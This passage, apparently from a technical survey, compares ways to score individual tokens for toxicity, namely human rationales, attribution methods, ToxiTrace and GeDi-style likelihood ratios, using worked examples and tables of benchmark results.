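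The first step is to write each annotator's highlights as a row of zeros and ones and average the rows. The second is to pass the averages $a_i$ through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$g_i = \frac{\exp(a_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the target concentrates on the words with the most votes. Take the invented post "Those refugees are filthy parasites":

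| | Those | refugees | are | filthy | parasites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Annotator 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Target at $\tau = 1$ | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Target at $\tau = 0.2$ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

At a temperature of 1, the target for "parasites" is less than three times the target for "are", even though all three annotators marked "parasites" and none marked "are". Mathew and colleagues therefore tuned the temperature on validation data. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, used 0.2 when they rebuilt the model with the recommended settings. At that temperature, each additional annotator who marks a word multiplies its target by about 5.3.

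Training then minimizes the usual classification loss plus a penalty for attention that differs from the target:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \lambda \sum_i g_i \log \alpha_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the model's attention to word $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Mathew and colleagues got the best classification results with $\lambda = 100$. If the model spreads its attention evenly, with 0.2 on each word, the sum contributes 1.61 to the loss before multiplication by $\lambda$. If its attention matches the target at $\tau = 0.2$, the contribution falls to its minimum of 0.62. Starting from even attention, training raises the weight on "parasites" and lowers it on the other four words. This includes "filthy", because its target of 0.15 is below 0.2.

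The softmax target would make a poor harm score for the same reason, since it only scores words relative to others in the same post. Mathew and colleagues gave normal posts a uniform target, so each word of a harmless five-word post would get 0.2, more than "filthy" gets here. The averages from the first step don't have this problem, and subtracting them from 1 gives loss weights of 1, 0.67, 1, 0.33 and 0.

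### Plausibility and faithfulness

Mathew and colleagues evaluated the resulting classifiers on plausibility, which is how well the words a model highlights match those that people highlight, and faithfulness, which is how well the highlighted words reflect what the model relied on. A classifier's highlights would be plausible but not faithful if it highlighted "parasites", the word people would highlight, but based its decision on "refugees".

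HateXplain measures plausibility in three ways. Token F1 is F1 computed over individual tokens. Overlap F1 (usually called IOU F1, for intersection over union) gives credit for a partial match, but only when the overlap exceeds 0.5. Suppose the human rationale is "filthy parasites". If a model highlights "refugees are filthy parasites", the overlap is 2/4, which is not enough. If it leaves out "are", the overlap is 2/3, which counts as a match. The third metric, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), uses the model's scores to compute precision and recall at every cutoff instead of a fixed one. A model that ranks every human-marked word above every unmarked word gets the maximum of 1.

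Two metrics capture faithfulness. If $p(x)$ is the model's probability for its predicted class on text $x$, and $r$ is the set of words it highlights, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

Suppose the model gives the invented post a 0.90 probability of being hate speech. Without "filthy parasites" the probability falls to 0.30, and with only those two words it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. Sufficiency is negative if the model is more confident with the highlighted words alone than with the whole post.

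The original results, with attention used to pick the highlighted words, were mixed:

| Model | Accuracy | Overlap F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.621 | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Same, trained on rationales | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
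| Same, trained on rationales | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |

Training with human rationales made the recurrent network, an LSTM, highlight words much more like people do. It made BERT's highlights less like people's, even though the extra loss was meant to move BERT's attention toward the human highlights. One possible reason is that Mathew and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best classification, not the best highlights. Both models became slightly more accurate.

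### Does matching people cost accuracy?

Resck and colleagues expected a trade-off, because a model that has to rely on the words people choose can't freely use other words that help it predict the label. To study this, they added a loss that compares the human rationale with random words from the same post:

$$-\log \frac{\exp g(\text{rationale})}{\sum_{j} \exp g(\text{sample}_j)}.$$

Here $g$ is the model's raw score for the correct class. The samples are the rationale and, in the main experiments, two random selections of words. The loss falls as the score for the rationale alone rises relative to the scores for the random words. The loss doesn't act on attention, so it also works for models without it.

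They first tested a small version of BERT on HateXplain without the offensive posts, training only its final layer. An optimizer produced 30 versions with different balances between this loss and the ordinary one. The ordinary model had an accuracy of 84.8%. The version with the most plausible highlights gained 1.1 points of AUPRC and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. About half of the posts already had a perfect AUPRC, and the gain on the others was 3.3 points. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies gained 7.0 points of AUPRC but lost 9.4 points of accuracy. So the trade-off on HateXplain was small for the BERT models, at least when most of the network was frozen.

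Eilertsen and colleagues found almost no downside when they trained the whole network. Their method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), starts with a mask of zeros and ones. A word gets a 1 if at least half of the annotators who supplied a rationale highlighted it, which means two out of three or one out of two. The method then penalizes the squared difference between the mask and the attention weights of one head in BERT's ninth layer. The penalty applies only to hateful and offensive posts.

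SRA's accuracy was 0.696, about the same as that of the earlier BERT models. Its overlap F1 was 0.539, 2.4 times the best earlier result, and its token F1 was 0.651. Precision was 0.937 and recall 0.579, so people had usually marked the words it highlighted, but it missed many of the words they had marked. If its highlights were used as loss masks, they would rarely remove a word outside the rationale but would leave about 40% of the rationale in the training targets.

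SRA scored 0.753 on AUPRC, lower than the earlier results for ordinary BERT (0.778) and the recurrent network trained on rationales (0.841). Since AUPRC doesn't depend on a cutoff, part of SRA's advantage on the other two metrics may come from how many words it highlights rather than from ranking them better.

The two studies also have conflicting results on whether rationales make classifiers fairer to the groups that posts mention. Mathew and colleagues measured how well a classifier separates toxic from normal posts that mention the same group. BERT's combined score for ten groups rose from 0.762 to 0.807 with rationales. SRA scored only 0.714, but the rationales don't seem to be the cause, because the same setup scored 0.717 without them and its score barely changed as Eilertsen and colleagues gave them more weight. It is therefore hard to tell from these experiments whether highlighting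 group names helps or hurts a classifier.

Errors in the labels limit all of these comparisons. Two researchers reviewed 597 test posts that SRA had apparently misclassified and judged 335 of the original labels problematic. Without those 335 posts, F1 averaged over the three classes rose from 0.682 to 0.796. This increase overstates the effect of label errors, since the researchers reviewed only the model's apparent errors and removing errors always raises a score. But their review suggests that many of the rationales justify labels that other people would reject.

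### Graded scores or a majority vote

Mathew and colleagues kept the annotators' disagreement in their averages, while Eilertsen and colleagues discarded it, much as the SemEval organizers did by taking a majority vote on each character. Voting shortens the rationales considerably. In the data Resck and colleagues prepared this way, the average hate speech rationale has 3.4 words.

Muscato and colleagues compared the options directly. They retrained SRA with several versions of the human marks, including every word that any annotator had highlighted, randomly sampled words, and graded scores. The graded versions also replaced the majority label of each post with the annotators' split, such as two thirds hate speech and one third offensive. On HateXplain the results were:

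| Marks used in training | Accuracy | Overlap F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| Any annotator | 0.674 | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 |
| Random words | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| Graded, KL divergence loss | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Graded, soft cross-entropy loss | 0.687 | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that the metrics generally favor the softer versions, but the evidence is weak. One of these versions beat the majority vote on token F1 and AUPRC, while the other did worse on all four metrics. Their losses, KL divergence and cross-entropy, should have nearly the same effect because they differ only by a constant when the target is fixed. The large gap between the results presumably comes from details such as scaling, or from chance, as each version was trained with one random seed. Random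 words also produced the highest overlap F1, which is a good reason to distrust small differences on that metric.

The graded versions predicted the annotators' split over the labels better than the majority version did. But the version trained on every highlighted word did almost as well, even though it used majority labels.

On a Portuguese dataset of 7,000 Instagram comments, the majority version of SRA matched human highlights better, with a token F1 of 0.745 against 0.655 for the better of the two graded versions. Two experts labeled those comments and agreed much more often (alpha was 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for rationales). Grading may be more useful where annotators disagree more, though two datasets are too few to establish this.

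The best argument for graded scores is that they keep information that a majority vote discards. A word that one of three annotators highlighted is more likely to be harmful than one that nobody highlighted, yet a majority mask treats them the same. The one annotator may have recognized a coded insult that the others missed. Muscato and colleagues worry that a majority view can silence the people best placed to notice subtle harm. When used in the training loss, graded scores also avoid a jump from full training on a word to none when a second annotator highlights it.

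A majority vote removes accidental highlights better than graded scores do. If each of three annotators independently has a 5% chance of highlighting a harmless word by accident, graded scores would remove 5% of the training on such words on average, whereas a majority vote would mask them only 0.7% of the time. Three annotators also give only a rough estimate of how a larger group would divide. If half of all possible annotators would highlight a word, three of them would still be unanimous a quarter of the time. A developer with a definite policy on what the model should learn may also not need a record of annotators' disagreement with it.

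Neither method solves the problem with group names. In the post about immigration, graded scores would give "islamic" a 1 and "idiot" a 0.33, so the model would train on the insult at two thirds of the normal weight and not at all on the name of the religion. Annotators agreed about "islamic" because it helped to justify the label. To get usable loss weights, a developer would have to ask annotators which words a model shouldn't learn to write.

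## Attributions read off document-level toxicity classifiers

Labels for whole comments are much more common than marked spans. The SemEval organizers collected spans for only about 0.5% of the labeled comments in Civil Comments. A classifier trained on document labels outputs one score per text, but to do so it must learn something about which words matter. Input attribution recovers some of this information by dividing the classifier's output among the words of its input, so a developer can get per-token scores without asking people to mark spans.

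Attribution scores describe how one classifier arrived at one output, so they can misstate how harmful each word is. A harmful word can get a low score if another insult was already enough for the classifier to label the text toxic. Words that often appeared in toxic training comments can get high scores even when they are harmless.

### Five ways to divide the output

Call the classifier's toxicity score for a text $f(x)$ and the attribution of its $i$th word $a_i$.

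Attention weights are the attributions that need the least extra computation, because some networks already compute them to classify text. A softmax over the network's raw scores $e_i$ gives the weights, $a_i = \exp(e_i)/\sum_j \exp(e_j)$, and the network classifies the average of the words' vectors, weighted by $a_i$. A high weight doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the toxicity score, and each vector already contains information from neighboring words. Pluciński and Klimczak (2021), in *GHOST at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, summarize a dispute about whether attention weights explain predictions. Some researchers found that very different weights often lead to the same prediction, and concluded that the weights can't explain it. Others replied that attention can still be informative if researchers are clear about what they mean by an explanation.

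Erasure removes one word and measures how far the score falls:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without word } i).$$

This works with any classifier, but a text of $n$ words needs $n + 1$ runs.

Gradient methods measure how quickly the output changes when a word's vector changes slightly. The gradient can be tiny for an important word if the score is already near its maximum. Integrated gradients gets around this by starting from an empty baseline text $x'$, moving in small steps to the real text, and averaging the gradient along the way:

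$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + u(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, du.$$

Here $x_i$ is one number in the input. A word's vector has many numbers, so the word's attribution is the sum of their attributions. The attributions of all the words add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) deletes random sets of words, runs the classifier on each altered text, and fits a simple linear model to the results. If $z_i$ is 1 when word $i$ is still there and 0 when it isn't, LIME chooses $b$ and the $a_i$ to minimize

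$$\sum_z \pi(z) \Bigl( f(z) - b - \sum_i a_i z_i \Bigr)^2$$

where $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to altered texts that are close to the original. LIME often also limits how many words can have a nonzero $a_i$.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The attribution is the average change in the score when word $i$ joins a subset $S$ of the other words:

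$$a_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \bigl( f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \bigr).$$

The fractions weight the subsets as if the words were added one at a time in random order. A 20-word comment has more than a million subsets, so SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) estimates the values from a sample, using a weighted regression similar to LIME's.

### Two insults in one comment

Consider a logistic classifier with a bias of $-3$ and a weight of 6 for each of the words "stupid" and "idiot". All other words have a weight of 0. Its score is

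$$f = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(3 - 6z_1 - 6z_2)}.$$

A comment with neither "stupid" nor "idiot" scores 0.0474, a comment with one of them scores 0.9526, and "You stupid idiot" scores 0.9999. Erasing "idiot" from "You stupid idiot" lowers the score by only 0.047, because "stupid" is enough to keep it high. Erasing "idiot" from a comment with no other insult lowers the score by 0.905.

The Shapley value takes both cases into account. If "idiot" arrives first, it adds 0.905, and if it arrives second, it adds 0.047. The average is 0.476. The other methods compare as follows:

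| Method | The only insult in a comment | Each of two insults |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the actual text | 0.271 | 0.0007 |
| Erasure | 0.905 | 0.047 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.905 | 0.476 |
| LIME, all altered texts weighted equally | 0.905 | 0.476 |
| Shapley value | 0.905 | 0.476 |

LIME's result depends on how it weights the texts. If the text with both insults has a weight of 1, each text with only one insult has a weight of 0.5, and the text with neither has a weight of 0.1, LIME's value for each insult falls to about 0.22.

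None of these numbers is a probability that "idiot" is harmful. Suppose a developer sets the loss weight to 1 minus the erasure score. The weight on "idiot" would be about 0.1 when it is the only insult but 0.95 when "stupid" is next to it, so the model would learn insults more strongly from the more abusive comment. With Shapley values, the weight would be 0.52 in the comment with two insults and about 0.90 in a comment with ten.

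Attributing the log-odds instead of the probability would solve the problem here, because the example classifier adds up its words' contributions, and each insult adds exactly 6 to the log-odds in any comment. Neural networks don't combine words by simple addition, so a word's attribution can still depend on its neighbors.

Developers therefore often rescale attributions within each text. Dividing by the sum gives two insults in the same text 0.5 each but a lone insult 1, so the value still depends on the number of insults. Dividing by the largest value gives every insult 1, but it also gives 1 to some word in every harmless text. Suppose "Danube" has a weight of 0.1 instead of 0. A sentence about the river gets a clearly harmless score of 0.05, but either rescaling gives "Danube" a 1.

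### From attributions to spans

Building a loss mask from attributions requires a rule for which ones are high enough to flag. Pluciński and Klimczak compared two rules for attention weights. One flags every word whose weight is above a fixed value (0.12 worked best), and the other flags the highest-weighted words until they account for a set share of the total weight (48% worked best). With SHAP, scores rescaled to sum to 1 worked better than raw scores.

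Both rules can force a flag where none belongs. The share rule always flags at least one word. With a cutoff of 0.12, any comment of eight words or fewer must have a flagged word, since eight weights that sum to 1 can't all be below 0.125. Pluciński and Klimczak suspect that tuned thresholds caused some of their false alarms. They chose the thresholds by F1 against marked spans, so the method still needed some span labels.

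Rusert (2021), in *NLP UIOWA at Semeval-2021 Task 5*, flagged words with above-average attention, which needs no tuning but flags something in nearly every text. Rusert's version of erasure measures how much the toxicity score drops when each word is removed, then removes and flags words, largest drop first, until the classifier no longer labels the text toxic. In the example above, it would correctly flag both "stupid" and "idiot". But if "idiot" had a weight of 2 instead of 6, removing "stupid" would lower the score to 0.27, and the procedure would stop without flagging "idiot".

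Satława and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each comment by treating their span detector's scores as probabilities that raters marked a character. Attribution scores aren't probabilities of this kind, so the method doesn't carry over to them.

### The SemEval results

Several SemEval entrants tried attribution, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected their scores. All of them used the contest's test set and character F1:

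| Classifier | Source of the word scores | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Erasure | 38.29 |
| LSTM, modified to make attention easier to interpret | Attention | 49.70 |
| LSTM | Attention | 50.07 |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 58.88 |
| Linear support vector machine | LIME | 59.21 |
| BERT | SHAP | 59.87 |
| BERT trained on spans | Direct prediction | 65.13 |
| Winning ensemble trained on spans | Direct prediction | 70.83 |

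Attribution did clearly worse than training on spans, including when the same team tried both. Pluciński and Klimczak's plain BERT detector beat their SHAP system by 5.3 points, and their ensemble beat it by 8.7. The entrants who used LIME found a similar gap, and *LISAC FSDM USMBA at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports a score of 67.84 for their span-trained model. Even a list of 119 words learned from the spans scored 64.98, higher than any attribution method.

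The ranking of the attribution methods is less certain, because the classifiers and their training data differed. For example, Rusert's erasure score is from an LSTM trained on the contest's comments. Rusert also trained the LSTM on five other datasets, and erasure beat attention on three of them:

| Training data | Attention | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Contest comments plus harmless Wikipedia comments | 50.1 | 38.3 |
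| Offensive tweets (OLID) | 50.1 | 44.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 39.4 | 43.3 |
| Hateful and abusive tweets (Founta) | 35.2 | 41.9 |
| Hateful posts on Gab | 17.4 | 20.8 |
| Offensive and hateful tweets (Davidson) | 22.8 | 18.6 |

The choice of training data mattered more than the choice between these two methods, but larger datasets weren't reliably better. Training on OLID's 13,240 tweets gave better results than training on the 159,571 Wikipedia comments. Flagging only the words that both methods chose raised the average over the six datasets slightly, to 37.9. A vote among three of the systems reached 55.1.

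A programming error also lowered Rusert's scores. The system often shifted flags by a few characters when it converted words back to positions in the comment. In "dumb things", for example, it flagged "thin" instead of "dumb". Of 100 comments with missed spans, 75 had this error. In the other 25, the system missed an insult because the comment contained a stronger one, as in the two-insult example. In a comment that calls someone stupid, a "total poser" and a fool, it flagged only "stupid" and "fool".

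Pluciński and Klimczak saw a similar result with attention, which missed many more toxic words than SHAP did. Their explanation is that a model can give most of its attention to one very toxic word, which is enough to classify the comment. If so, low attention on the other words would be poor evidence that they are harmless.

LIME on a linear classifier nearly matched SHAP on BERT. A linear text classifier usually adds up one weight per word, so LIME would mostly recover those weights and produce something close to a word list learned from document labels. Some entrants used the method to get more training data instead of final scores. Ding and Jurgens (2021), in *HamiltonDinggg at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, used LIME's output to expand a span detector's training set and scored 67.15, just below the median.

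Schouten and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, applying four attribution methods to the same BERT classifier. One was DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a baseline input. They trained one classifier on each dataset and tested it on both:

| Method | SemEval, same source | SemEval, trained on HateXplain | HateXplain, same source | HateXplain, trained on SemEval |
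|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 53.6 | 33.2 | 44.1 | 39.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 57.6 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 34.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 33.7 | 17.5 | 27.3 | 27.2 |
| LIME | 45.9 | 17.6 | 40.6 | 23.5 |
| BERT trained on spans | 64.4 | 25.7 | 74.9 | 42.7 |

On text from the training source, changing only the attribution method changed F1 by 24 points on SemEval and 27 on HateXplain. Integrated gradients did best, but span training beat it. On text from the other source, attribution kept 62% of its F1 on average, compared with 50% for the span-trained models, and two of the four attribution methods beat span-trained BERT when the training data was HateXplain. So attribution may be competitive when a developer has no annotated spans from the kind of text to be scored, although general word lists did even better.

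In the same experiments, Schouten and colleagues rescaled the attributions to sum to 1, and integrated gradients then flagged words in 80% of the harmless comments from Civil Comments and 93% of the normal posts in HateXplain. Screening whole comments first helped here too, lowering these figures to about 5% and 19%.

A different approach is to train the classifier to choose the words itself. *MUTEX* (2026) tests this on Urdu. One part of the model selects some of the words, and a second part has to classify the text from those words alone. The loss adds a penalty for each selected word:

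$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda |R|$$

where $R$ is the selection. A larger $\lambda$ makes the model select fewer words. With document labels only, this method reached an F1 of 53.8%, which was 6.2% below training on spans. The penalty could cause the same problem as before, though, since the model saves on it by leaving out a second insult when one is enough.

### ToxiTrace and shaping the gradients

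*ToxiTrace* trains a Chinese toxicity classifier so that its gradients are larger on toxic words, whereas the methods so far try to explain a classifier that is already trained. Attribution is harder in Chinese because the usual models treat each character as a token, while insults tend to have several characters. Picking the highest-scoring tokens can therefore highlight fragments that mean little by themselves.

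Training starts with ordinary document labels. The developers then calculate a saliency score for each token,

$$s_i = \left\| \mathbf{e}_i \odot \frac{\partial \log P(y \mid x)}{\partial \mathbf{e}_i} \right\|_2,$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the token's vector, $P(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for the label, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors number by number. They extract the stretches with high saliency and give them, together with the comment, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model. Gemini returns a corrected list of toxic spans, which become targets for the next stage.

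That stage uses the size of the gradient, $g_i$, without multiplying by the token's vector. One loss pairs each toxic token $t$ with each harmless token $h$ in the same comment and averages this penalty over the pairs:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (g_t - g_h)\bigr).$$

If a toxic token has a gradient of 0.5 and a harmless one has 0.9, the pair adds 1.4 to the loss. A pair adds zero only when the toxic token's gradient exceeds the harmless token's by at least 1.

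A second loss constrains gradient sizes directly by penalizing harmless tokens whose gradients are above the 15th percentile for the comment and toxic tokens whose gradients are below 1.1 times the comment's maximum. No token can reach that second threshold, so the loss keeps pushing all the toxic gradients up. A third loss is meant to sharpen the boundary between toxic and harmless comments. It uses explanations in which another Gemini model argues both that each comment is toxic and that it is harmless.

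The program extracts spans by finding sudden rises and falls in saliency. It first calculates the average saliency and the median change between neighboring tokens. A span starts where saliency is above average and has just risen by more than the median change. It ends before a fall of more than the median change, once the saliency levels off again. For example, the values 0.10, 0.20, 0.90, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.10 have an average of 0.38 and a median change of 0.10, so the span covers the third and fourth tokens. A rule that picked the top 15% of tokens would keep at most one of the two. The program then repeats the scan from right to left and merges the results.

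The results below are for the 2,533 Chinese texts with marked spans. A predicted span counts as correct for overlap F1 if it overlaps a marked one by more than half. Attention, LIME and integrated gradients used an ordinary RoBERTa classifier and the top-15% rule:

| Method | Overlap F1 | Character precision | Character recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 37.5 | 47.7 | 25.4 | 42 seconds |
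| LIME | 38.5 | 33.9 | 81.6 | 27 minutes |
| Saliency, top 15% | 52.3 | 50.2 | 45.7 | 2 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 59.1 | 76.5 | 37.0 | 1.2 hours |
| Saliency, contiguous spans | 65.1 | 61.8 | 58.3 | 2 minutes |
| ToxiTrace | 77.9 | 70.1 | 83.5 | 2 minutes |
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 77.9 | 63.9 | 90.0 | 15 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 | 74.2 | 86.0 | 1.5 hours |

ToxiTrace did much better than the other attribution methods and matched Qwen3-8B in about a seventh of the time. Speed matters for scoring a pretraining corpus, since at these rates a million comments would take about 20 days with integrated gradients and about 13 hours with ToxiTrace.

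Much of ToxiTrace's advantage comes from extracting contiguous spans, which added 12.7 points to the ordinary classifier's overlap F1. The new training added another 12.8. *ToxiTrace* doesn't report integrated gradients with contiguous spans, so its lead over that method is probably exaggerated. The paper's character F1 scores also seem inconsistent with the precision and recall in its table, which imply 60.0 rather than the reported 55.2 for the ordinary classifier with contiguous spans, and 76.2 rather than 77.6 for ToxiTrace.

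ToxiTrace also doesn't learn from document labels alone, because Gemini supplied the training spans. Without Gemini's corrections, using only the classifier's own salient spans as targets, overlap F1 was 72.0. This was still 6.9 points above the ordinary classifier, so shaping the gradients helped even without a language model's spans. Removing the two gradient losses lowered the score to 65.2, almost exactly the ordinary classifier's score. Accuracy on whole comments rose by about a point with the training.

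ToxiTrace's spans also seem faithful, in that its classifier relies on the words it highlights. Masking the extracted spans lowered the toxicity score more in ToxiTrace than in the ordinary classifier. Some of this difference could be because ToxiTrace extracts more text, but masking the same number of random tokens slightly raised its average score, from 0.887 to 0.902.

### Shortcuts and group names

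A faithful attribution can still be a bad harm score, because classifiers learn shortcuts. If a group's name appears mostly in toxic comments, a classifier may learn to use the name as evidence of toxicity. If such a name has a weight of 4 in the logistic classifier above, a neutral sentence that mentions the group scores 0.73, and erasure attributes 0.68 of that to the name. This attribution describes the classifier accurately, and a more faithful method would only show the shortcut more clearly.

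For example, Rusert found that the system flagged "trump" as toxic, apparently because the name was more common in the toxic training comments than in the harmless ones. The toxic comments came from news sites and the harmless ones from Wikipedia's discussion pages, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell the two sources apart. Of 100 comments with false alarms, 19 had a harmless word that the classifier had learned to associate with toxicity.

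Schouten and colleagues counted how often each kind of detector wrongly flagged the target of an attack, using samples of its errors on the dataset it wasn't trained on:

| | Wrongly flagged a target, tested on HateXplain | Same, tested on SemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Best general word list | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Best attribution method | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| BERT trained on spans | 5.5% | 2.2% |

Attribution wrongly flagged group names less often than span-trained BERT did, but this doesn't show that it avoids the problem. A detector that flags less text has fewer chances to flag a group's name, and attribution flagged nothing in 34% of its errors on HateXplain and 71% on SemEval, compared with 16% and 19% for BERT. HateXplain's raters also often highlighted group names, and flagging a name they had marked wouldn't count as an error.

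A developer doesn't have to accept the classifier's shortcuts, because training can change which words have large gradients. *ToxiTrace* does this, but the training moves the gradients toward whatever the training spans contain. The prompt that asked Gemini for spans included three worked examples, all of which mark a group as toxic content. In one, about taxi drivers in the city of Xiamen, the correct answer is "Henan people", "Jiangxi people" and "pretty ruthless". In another, it is "black people", "have guns" and "have drugs". Gemini probably marked many group names as a result, and the losses would then have raised the classifier's gradients on them.

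Marking group names as toxic wouldn't show up as a fault in the test scores. *ToxiTrace* illustrates its overlap metric with "Henan people" as the marked toxic span, so at least some of the reference labels include group names. A developer could instead put group names among the harmless tokens, so that the losses push their gradients down, but *ToxiTrace* doesn't test this. Even if it worked, a small gradient wouldn't prove that the classifier ignores a name. The gradient for "idiot" was only 0.0007 in a comment where that word alone would have been enough for the classifier to label it toxic.

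## GeDi and likelihood ratios from class-conditional language models

A pair of language models can score each token in a text and add up the scores to classify the text. One model is trained to predict toxic text and the other harmless text, and a token counts as evidence of toxicity if the first model gives it a higher probability than the second. Attribution instead starts with a score for the whole text and divides it among the words. Both methods need only document labels.

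A class-conditional language model can model both toxic and clean text in one network. Developers label each training text by putting a control code, such as "toxic" or "clean", at the start, then train the model to predict the next token. Changing the code changes the model's predictions. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) built such a model by fine-tuning a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on labeled comments. They steered a larger model away from toxic text by comparing the probabilities of possible next tokens under the two codes. The same comparison gives a score for every token of an existing text.

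### From Bayes' rule to a token score

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is toxic equal the odds before reading it multiplied by how much more probable the text is under the toxic code than under the clean one. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so taking logs turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{toxic} \mid x)}{P(\text{clean} \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{clean})} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad s_t = \log \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{toxic})}{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{clean})}.$$

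Each $s_t$ is a log-likelihood ratio and can serve as a per-token score. Suppose "idiot" has probability 0.02 under the toxic code and 0.001 under the clean one. The ratio is 20 and the score is 3.0. If toxic and clean texts are equally common, this token alone raises the probability that the text is toxic from 0.5 to 20/21, or 0.95. If one text in a hundred is toxic, it raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.17. A function word with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55 scores 0.09.

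Harmless words in toxic comments mostly score near zero, because the model gives them similar probabilities under both codes. For example, "Danube" is improbable under either code after "You stupid idiot, the", so its score should be close to zero, whereas an onset label would flag it. The calculation also takes less compute than erasure, because the model needs to process the text only once with each code.

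The scores add up exactly to the log-odds, so a second insult doesn't lose its score merely because the total is already high, as it did with erasure. But each score depends on the preceding text. If "idiot" is likely after "stupid" under both codes, it scores lower there than it would alone.

### Dividing by length

GeDi doesn't use the exact sum. Krause and colleagues found that generation was more robust when they divided the log-probabilities by the length of the text so far, which changes the log-odds to

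$$b + \frac{\alpha}{t} \sum_{j=1}^{t} s_j$$

where $b$ is the prior log-odds and $\alpha$ is a scale that the model learns. The sum thus becomes an average multiplied by a constant.

Averaging could help with a text of a hundred function words that score 0.09 each. Their exact sum is 9, which puts the probability of toxicity above 0.999 even though none of the words is offensive. With averaging and $\alpha = 1$, the probability is 0.52. The drawback is that a single insult with a score of 3.0 contributes 0.3 in a text of ten tokens but only 0.03 in a text of a hundred. A larger $\alpha$ raises both contributions, but the second is still a tenth of the first.

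Averaging also changes what a new token does to the total. If $\bar{s}_{t-1}$ is the average score of the earlier tokens, token $t$ changes the log-odds by

$$\frac{\alpha}{t}\left(s_t - \bar{s}_{t-1}\right).$$

A token now raises the log-odds of toxicity only if its score is above the average of the tokens before it. If the first four tokens average 1.0 and the fifth is a function word with a score of 0.09, the log-odds fall by $0.18\alpha$. A developer who wants loss weights should therefore use the $s_t$ themselves, not the changes in GeDi's output.

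The training method affects the scores too. The ordinary loss, $L_g$, only teaches the model to predict text with the right code. Krause and colleagues add a classification loss, $L_d$, which penalizes the model when the averaged scores give the wrong label for a whole text:

$$L = \lambda L_g + (1 - \lambda) L_d.$$

With $\lambda$ below 1, the model classified texts more accurately but predicted their tokens less well. Its scores then depend partly on what best separates the two classes, and not only on how probable a token is in toxic text compared with clean text.

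### Steering a larger model

To steer generation, Krause and colleagues multiply the larger model's probability for each possible next token by the 30th power of GeDi's probability that the text would be clean with that token added. If that probability is 0.9 for one token and 0.8 for another, this favors the first by a factor of about 34. They also remove many of the tokens that GeDi rates worst. A conventional classifier that reads left to right would have to run once for every token in the vocabulary, typically more than 20,000, but GeDi scores them all with one run per code.

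GeDi's main results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and are now mostly of historical interest. People rated the toxicity of generated text from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). The unsteered model averaged 1.45, and the model steered by GeDi averaged 1.17 when GeDi's training included the classification loss and 1.13 when it didn't. Ratings of linguistic quality didn't fall. Generation took 0.060 seconds per token with GPT-2 alone, 0.095 with GeDi, and 3.1 with PPLM, an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal state using a classifier's gradients.

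Text generated with the detoxification guide sometimes stopped in the middle of a sentence. Krause and colleagues suggest that the guide could not assign a high probability to the clean class until the text had ended, which favored ending early. They fixed this by adding 2 to the log-odds of the clean class. The token that ends a text can therefore get a strongly "clean" score for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

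### DExperts and FUDGE

DExperts replaces the control codes with two separate models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and an "expert" on about 1.4 million that no annotator had. The probability of each candidate token is then

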